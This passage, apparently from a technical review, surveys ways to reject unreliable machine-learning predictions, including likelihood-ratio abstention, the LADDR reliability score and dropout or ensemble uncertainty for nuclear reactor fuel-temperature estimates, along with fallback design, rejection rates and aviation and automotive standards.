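Shah and colleagues propose that no group's error should rise when the selector becomes stricter. They prove that the conditional-variance rule satisfies this if it uses features such that, among people with the same feature values, the mean and variance of the outcome don't depend on group. They propose two ways to train a network towards such features, both of which require each person's group during training but not for prediction. In the artificial example, leaving X₂ out of the variance score protects the minority but raises the overall error from 0.088 to 0.100.

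Classification has the same problem. Shah and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues (2020), who found that rejecting more photographs of celebrities could lower accuracy for some groups.

A neighbour count would not fix the problem in the artificial example, because both groups have the same distribution of inputs. A minority query has plenty of neighbours, but most come from the majority, so group membership acts as a hidden variable. Ensembles and Bayesian networks without group membership as an input learn the same pooled variance, and dropout variance doesn't measure this noise.

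### Rules that combine support and uncertainty

The simplest combined rule accepts a prediction only if its support is high enough and its uncertainty is low enough. It rejects predictions in noisy regions with plenty of data and in empty regions where an ensemble agrees. If each test accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the two together accept at least 90%. A weighted sum of the scores is less strict, because strong agreement in an ensemble can make up for a lack of nearby data. Separate thresholds show whether a rejection is due to missing data or high uncertainty.

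Both tests can still pass a biased prediction. In the running example, they can pass the straight line's prediction of 0.46 at 1.2, which is about half the true value. But the line misses the labels of the two nearest examples by 0.32 and 0.65, so a rule that uses the model's past errors could reject the prediction.

Heng and Soh (2026), in *Know When to Abstain*, build such a rule for classification. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. It implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio

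density of inputs the model gets right / density of inputs it gets wrong

Their nearest-neighbour version divides the training examples into those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong. The score is log(v/u), where u is the distance from the query to its k-th nearest correct example and v is the distance to its k-th nearest wrong one. In practice, they average the logarithms of the distances to the nearest k examples in each set. They then add a multiple of a confidence score, which is the gap between the network's two highest outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

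They tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on mixtures of ImageNet with shifted versions such as sketches. The best possible ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The ordinary nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.474, the likelihood-ratio version 0.225, the confidence gap alone 0.200, and the last two combined 0.163. The gain was small for product reviews from new sources, where the best combination scored 0.387 and the highest class probability alone scored 0.401.

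A regression version could count a training prediction as wrong if its held-out error exceeds a tolerance. It would also need a limit on absolute distance, because log(v/u), like the trust score, depends only on a ratio. Heng and Soh's proof for the nearest-neighbour score assumes that both densities stay above a positive constant, so it does not cover empty regions.

The method also needs enough wrong predictions to learn from. Heng and Soh recommend setting k between 25 and 50, but a regression model with 500 training examples and a 2% error rate gets only ten of them wrong.

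## Use in nuclear, aviation and other safety-critical systems

Nuclear engineers have tried both support-based rejection and uncertainty estimates on simulations of the same reactor, the Experimental Breeder Reactor II. Two pumps drive liquid sodium through its core to cool the fuel. If one pump slows down, operators need to know the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which no sensor can measure. A neural network therefore estimates it from quantities that sensors measure, such as the coolant flow.

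The network belongs to the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), which recommends actions to the operators, such as speeding up the second pump. Another model uses the estimated temperature to forecast how the reactor will behave, and the recommendation depends on that forecast. An error in the estimated temperature can therefore lead to a wrong recommendation.

### LADDR

Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, introduce a support score called Laplacian distributed decay for reliability, or LADDR. They worked at North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory. The reliability that a stored example x gives to a new case x′ is

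L(x′, x) = exp(−2 · D(x′, x)), with D(x′, x) = √((x′ − x)ᵀV⁻¹(x′ − x))

V is a diagonal matrix whose entries set how slowly the reliability falls along each variable. D has the form of a Mahalanobis distance, but the designer chooses V instead of computing it from the covariance of the data.

The designer sets an "extrapolation diameter" for each variable, which is the width of the interval where a single example gives a reliability of at least 20%. With a diameter of 0.36, the reliability given by an example at 0.5 falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.08 from the example, and to 20% at 0.32 and 0.68.

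The formula compares the new case with the nearest stored example. Chen and colleagues map reliability over the whole input space by superimposing the curves of all the examples. If a designer adds the values, several distant examples can make up for the lack of a close one, as also happens with kernel mass.

Chen and colleagues call LADDR's score a "relative reliability". It is not a probability, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the prediction has an even chance of being right. They argue that the usual engineering definition of reliability, the ability to perform without failure for a given time, fits software badly because software doesn't wear out.

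### The loss-of-flow test

Chen and colleagues simulated 1,024 accidents in which one pump slows to between 51.6% and 100% of its normal speed. They used 10% of these data to train the network and build the knowledge base, and the rest for testing. They also tested the network on 250 accidents in which the pump slows to between 0% and 38.7% of its normal speed, a range absent from the training data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature.

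The network predicted fuel temperature from two inputs, the coolant flow and the temperature in the space above the core. LADDR used both inputs and the fuel temperature, so it tests support for the output as well as the inputs. A stored example adds little support if its fuel temperature differs from the prediction.

Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which they call arbitrary. The choice matters less because they also tuned the diameters. For a single stored example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 has the same effect as making every diameter 2.3 times as large.

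The diameters were tuned on training data for three goals. One setting accepted no wrong predictions but rejected 10.5% of the correct ones. Another rejected no correct predictions, but 11.6% of those it accepted were wrong. The third, which minimised the total number of wrong decisions, fell in between. All three had the same diameters for the two inputs and differed only in the diameter for the fuel temperature.

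The test results, with percentages calculated from the published counts, were:

| | Accidents like those in training | More severe accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 19,475 | 14,535 |
| Wrong before rejection | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Rejected | 25.8% | 50.0% |
| Wrong among accepted | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Correct predictions that LADDR rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

Rejection cut the error rate to about a fifth in both tests. In the more severe accidents this meant rejecting half of all predictions, and slightly more than half of the rejected ones were correct. Chen and colleagues accept losing these correct predictions because the training data contained too little evidence for them.

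The error rates before rejection are high because Chen and colleagues deliberately made the network inaccurate to give LADDR something to reject, which limits what the first column can show. The network was wrong almost as often in familiar accidents as in unfamiliar ones, so missing data can't explain most of its errors in the unfamiliar ones. LADDR probably caught many of these errors because the predicted temperature disagreed with the stored temperatures of similar cases. A well-trained network would seldom contradict its training data, so LADDR would find fewer such errors. Where the stored temperatures are good enough to expose a wrong prediction, the system could often output one of them instead of rejecting the prediction.

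The counts are also weaker evidence about future error rates than their size suggests, because successive predictions within one accident are nearly the same. The 14,460 accepted predictions, 635 of them errors, are therefore not 14,460 independent trials.

### Later work on LADDR

*Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions*, a second 2023 conference paper by Chen, Bao and Dinh, presents LADDR as a way to detect when a model is no longer relevant, whether operating conditions change suddenly or gradually. It reports that LADDR rejected poor predictions on unfamiliar accidents and reduced the overall error.

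*Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions* then appeared in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. It cites three older works on choosing the bandwidth of a density estimate, the setting that determines how far each example's influence reaches. LADDR uses an extrapolation diameter for the same purpose.

Manavi, Chen and Paglioni (2024), in *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions*, propose to base the distance on the variance of each variable, so that the designer wouldn't have to choose a diameter for each one. But how widely a variable ranges in the training data doesn't show how strongly the outcome depends on it. If the coolant flow varies a great deal and a small change in it heats the fuel sharply, a variance-based distance would extend each training example's influence too far. Manavi and colleagues planned to evaluate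 the change on models that predict numbers and models that predict categories.

LADDR's first test used only three variables. Chen and colleagues note that most training sets can have ten or more, and planned to test LADDR on such sets.

### Uncertainty estimates for the same temperature

In *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023) used a neural network's epistemic uncertainty to decide which estimates of the same fuel temperature to trust. They trained the feedforward network on 42 simulated accidents and estimated its uncertainty with 10,000 dropout passes.

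They set the threshold without any separate calibration data, at the level that 99% of the training examples stay below. They set the limit for an acceptable error in the same way, from the errors on the training examples. The results for dropout on three test sets were:

| Test accidents | Predictions | Error above the limit | Accepted | Error above the limit among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
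| More severe | 4,002 | 62.0% | 36.6% | 2.7% |
| Similar to training | 2,668 | 3.0% | 99.8% | 3.0% |
| Pump stops, no countermeasure | 4,001 | 95.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% |

The selector was very good at recognising unfamiliar accidents. Among familiar accidents, it missed all 79 predictions whose error was above the limit, although all of these errors were below 5 °C.

Wang and colleagues also tried stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the training steps so that the weights keep moving among values that fit the data. Saved versions of the network then serve as approximate samples from the posterior. Across all three test sets, 4.4% of the predictions the method accepted had errors above its limit, compared with 3.0% for dropout. In the accidents without a countermeasure, it accepted only seven of 4,001 predictions, four of which were wrong.

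The same method worked less well for a recurrent network, which takes earlier time steps into account, on a more complicated set of accidents. An ensemble of ten such networks, each of which also predicted a variance, accepted 3,968 of 11,578 predictions, and 25% of those had errors above the limit. But the limit was extremely strict because the networks fitted the training data closely. When Wang and colleagues relaxed it to 1.5 °C, none of the 3,968 accepted predictions had an error above it.

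The selector then rejected 31% of the predictions with acceptable errors, which was far too many, so Wang and colleagues raised the uncertainty threshold well above the highest value in the training data. With the new threshold, the ensemble accepted 5,690 predictions, of which three had errors above 1.5 °C, and rejected only 1.5% of those with acceptable errors. Wang and colleagues chose both limits using the same 14 accidents they report results for, so the results would probably be worse on new accidents. They also advise caution with a threshold so far above the training values.

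To choose the threshold, they penalized each accepted wrong prediction three times as heavily as each rejected correct one, because an undetected error in a reactor could have disastrous consequences. Even with this ratio, the selector should accept any prediction with less than a 25% chance of being wrong, since a prediction with probability p of being wrong carries an average penalty of 3p if accepted and 1 − p if rejected. Accepting only predictions with less than a 1% chance of being wrong requires a ratio of 99 to 1.

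These results don't show whether LADDR or an ensemble is the better choice for this reactor. The two studies used different accidents, inputs and error limits, and the LADDR study deliberately used a bad network.

### From simulations to plant data

Every temperature in both studies comes from GOTHIC, a program that simulates the flow of heat and coolant. Wang and colleagues treat its results as the truth. If GOTHIC simulates a pump failure incorrectly, the training data, the knowledge base and the test data all contain the same error, which neither study could detect. Data from a real plant would also contain sensor noise, instrument drift and missing readings.

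*AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) applies regression to data from a working nuclear plant. Detectors inside the core measure neutron flux, which indicates how much power each part of the core produces. Two types of deep-learning model predicted the detector readings over four fuel cycles with average errors of 1.1% and 3.0%, and with less than half the uncertainty of a commercial core simulator. Such a model could substitute for a broken detector or help recalibrate detectors between regular calibrations.

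The paper warns that a new fuel design or a different way of controlling the reaction could change the data substantially and make deep-learning models much less accurate. A support score would miss the change if the new fuel gave readings elsewhere in the core that resembled the training data but a different flux at the detector. The regular calibrations would help because they supply new measurements to compare with the predictions.

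The danger of an error depends on how the model is used. A model that only suggests which detector to recalibrate is not safety-critical in itself, but one that replaces a detector in the reactor's shutdown system would be.

### A fallback that works on the rejected cases

Gu and Easwaran describe rejection as a way to "fail safely", in which a traditional controller or a human operator takes over when the model lacks data. The system's safety then depends on how well this fallback handles the harder-than-average cases it receives. In LADDR's test on severe accidents, the network was wrong on 5.5% of the accepted predictions and 48% of the rejected ones. If the fallback had also been wrong on 48% of the rejected cases, the overall error rate would have been 26.7%, as if LADDR had rejected nothing. If the fallback had been wrong on only 2% of them, the overall error rate would have been 3.8%.

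No sensor can measure the fuel temperature, so the fallback for a rejected estimate has to be an action that is safe without it, such as assuming the highest plausible temperature and reducing the power. NAMAC would also have to withhold the forecast and recommendation that depend on the rejected estimate. If it kept using the last accepted temperature, its advice to the operators would be based on conditions that no longer hold.

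A reactor's fallback can be to shut down, although its fuel still needs cooling afterwards. An aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying, perhaps with a simpler controller that uses fewer measurements.

The fallback also needs enough time to work. Suppose an accident leaves 100 seconds before the fuel becomes too hot. If operators need 60 seconds to understand the situation and the second pump needs 20 seconds to speed up, the selector must raise the alarm within 20 seconds. If only 30 seconds are available, operators are too slow to serve as the fallback, and the system needs an automatic one. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the failing pump took between 1 and 452 seconds to stop, so one fallback may not suit every accident.

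### How many rejections a system can tolerate

Even a low rejection rate can produce more rejections than people can respond to. At ten predictions a second, rejecting 1% means 360 rejections an hour. If they are spread evenly, one prediction is missing every ten seconds, and the system can fill each tenth-of-a-second gap with the previous value. If all 360 occur in a row, the system has no prediction for 36 seconds.

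Rejections are more likely to come in runs than singly, because conditions that are unusual now will usually still be unusual at the next prediction, a tenth of a second later. Over a year of continuous operation, a 1% rejection rate amounts to about 88 hours. A selector that rejects every prediction during one 88-hour emergency, and no others all year, has the same average rate as one that rejects a single prediction every ten seconds. The designer therefore needs to know how long the runs last and when they occur, neither of which can be worked out from the average rate.

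*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists few false alarms and fast computation among the requirements for a detector that monitors a system as it runs. Waiting for several rejections in a row reduces false alarms. If the system hands over control after five, an isolated rejection has no effect, and the delay is only half a second at ten predictions a second. But successive inputs are similar, so one false rejection is often followed by another, and five in a row are much more common than they would be if rejections were independent.

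If the score hovers around the threshold, control could pass back and forth between the model and the fallback several times a second. The designer can prevent this with two thresholds. For instance, the fallback takes over when the score falls below 0.5, and the model takes control again only after the score has stayed above 0.7 for ten seconds.

Engineers can tolerate more rejections when the fallback causes little disruption. A selector whose rejections trigger a second sensor reading can reject far more often than one whose rejections shut down a power station. If false alarms cause too much disruption, operators may start to ignore them or switch the selector off, and so lose its protection.

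### Why the model and the selector fail together

Multiplying a model's error rate by the selector's miss rate gives the rate of undetected errors, but only if the miss rate holds for the errors that this particular model makes. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and the selector misses 5% of those errors, 0.05% of predictions, or one in 2,000, are undetected errors.

Now suppose that a fifth of the model's errors come from a fault in the training data that also misleads the selector, so that it accepts all of them, and that it misses 5% of the others. The rate of undetected errors is then

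1% · (0.2 · 100% + 0.8 · 5%) = 0.24%

which is almost five times the product. Doak and Darling, in *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions*, warn of this kind of dependence. Most methods for estimating uncertainty learn from data themselves, so they are open to the same gaps in knowledge as the models they are supposed to check.

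Measuring an input's distance from the stored training examples can flag predictions made where there is no data, because the distance is large there whatever the network outputs. It cannot detect an error shared by all the examples. If a miscalibrated thermometer recorded them all, the network learns the wrong temperatures, and its predictions match the stored examples.

The model and the selector also share their inputs during operation. If a flow sensor sticks at its normal value while the pump slows down, the network estimates a normal temperature and LADDR finds many similar examples. A check that uses other information is more independent. For instance, the system could use separate sensors to compare the heat leaving the core with the heat the cooling system removes.

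Engineers can measure the dependence directly by counting how many of the model's errors the selector accepts. LADDR accepted 13% of the wrong predictions in the first test and 10% in the second. These figures apply only to the network in that experiment. A better network makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be impossible to detect from its training data.

### Updating the knowledge base

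Chen and colleagues assume that people can check whether the training data is correct. This checking has to continue for as long as the system operates, because plants replace sensors, change fuel and find mistakes in old records.

Engineers have to update the knowledge base and the network together. If they add examples of a new fuel to the knowledge base without retraining the network, the selector starts to accept inputs that the network has learned nothing about. If they delete faulty records only from the knowledge base, the network keeps what it learned from them.

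Even correct new data can unexpectedly make the selector more permissive for every input, without any change to its settings. Designers often rescale each variable so that its training values run from 0 to 1, and LADDR's diameters are measured on this scale. If the training temperatures range from 400 to 600 °C, a diameter of 0.0254 corresponds to about 5 °C. One new example at 700 °C widens the range by half, so the same diameter then corresponds to about 7.6 °C.

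Each version of the system has to include the stored examples, the scaling, the distance settings, the threshold, the network's weights and the calibration set that engineers used to check them. If any of these changes, the old error rate no longer applies and engineers have to measure it again. For very low error rates, that can mean labelling hundreds of thousands of new cases, which is a good reason to release updates in batches. The system should also record which version made each decision and which stored examples supported it, so that engineers who later discover a faulty instrument can find every prediction that relied on its readings.

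New examples need measured outcomes. If the system stores its own accepted predictions as if they were measurements, each one makes similar predictions look better supported. When the inputs drift gradually, the stored examples can then drift with them, so that no input is far enough from them to be rejected. For the fuel temperature, which nobody can measure, new labels have to come from simulations or indirect evidence such as fuel inspections. After a concept shift, the engineers also have to remove old records that no longer hold.

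### Guidance for aviation and road vehicles

Aviation regulators express the same concern through the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define this domain for the learned component, show that the training and test data represent it, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it during operation.

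The concept paper refers to both the range and the distribution of the inputs. A check of the range alone would accept an input that falls in a gap in the training data, such as the query at 3 in the eight-point example. The paper sets objectives and lets the developer choose the method, so either a support score or an uncertainty estimate could form part of the evidence.

ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, covers the development process for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It also relies on a defined operational design domain for the learned component. The standard concerns the evidence developers produce at each stage and doesn't prescribe a rejection algorithm.

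For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Developers who follow it specify the inputs that a learned component has to handle, derive safety requirements for the data from those inputs, and keep checking the system after release. It does not prescribe a technique. A car maker that uses neighbour counts has to argue that the distance and threshold suit the vehicle's task, and one that uses an ensemble has to argue that its members' predictions differ where data are missing.

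Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2026) call quantifying uncertainty in machine learning "an important but underrated area" of nuclear engineering, where practical successes have often come before the theory.
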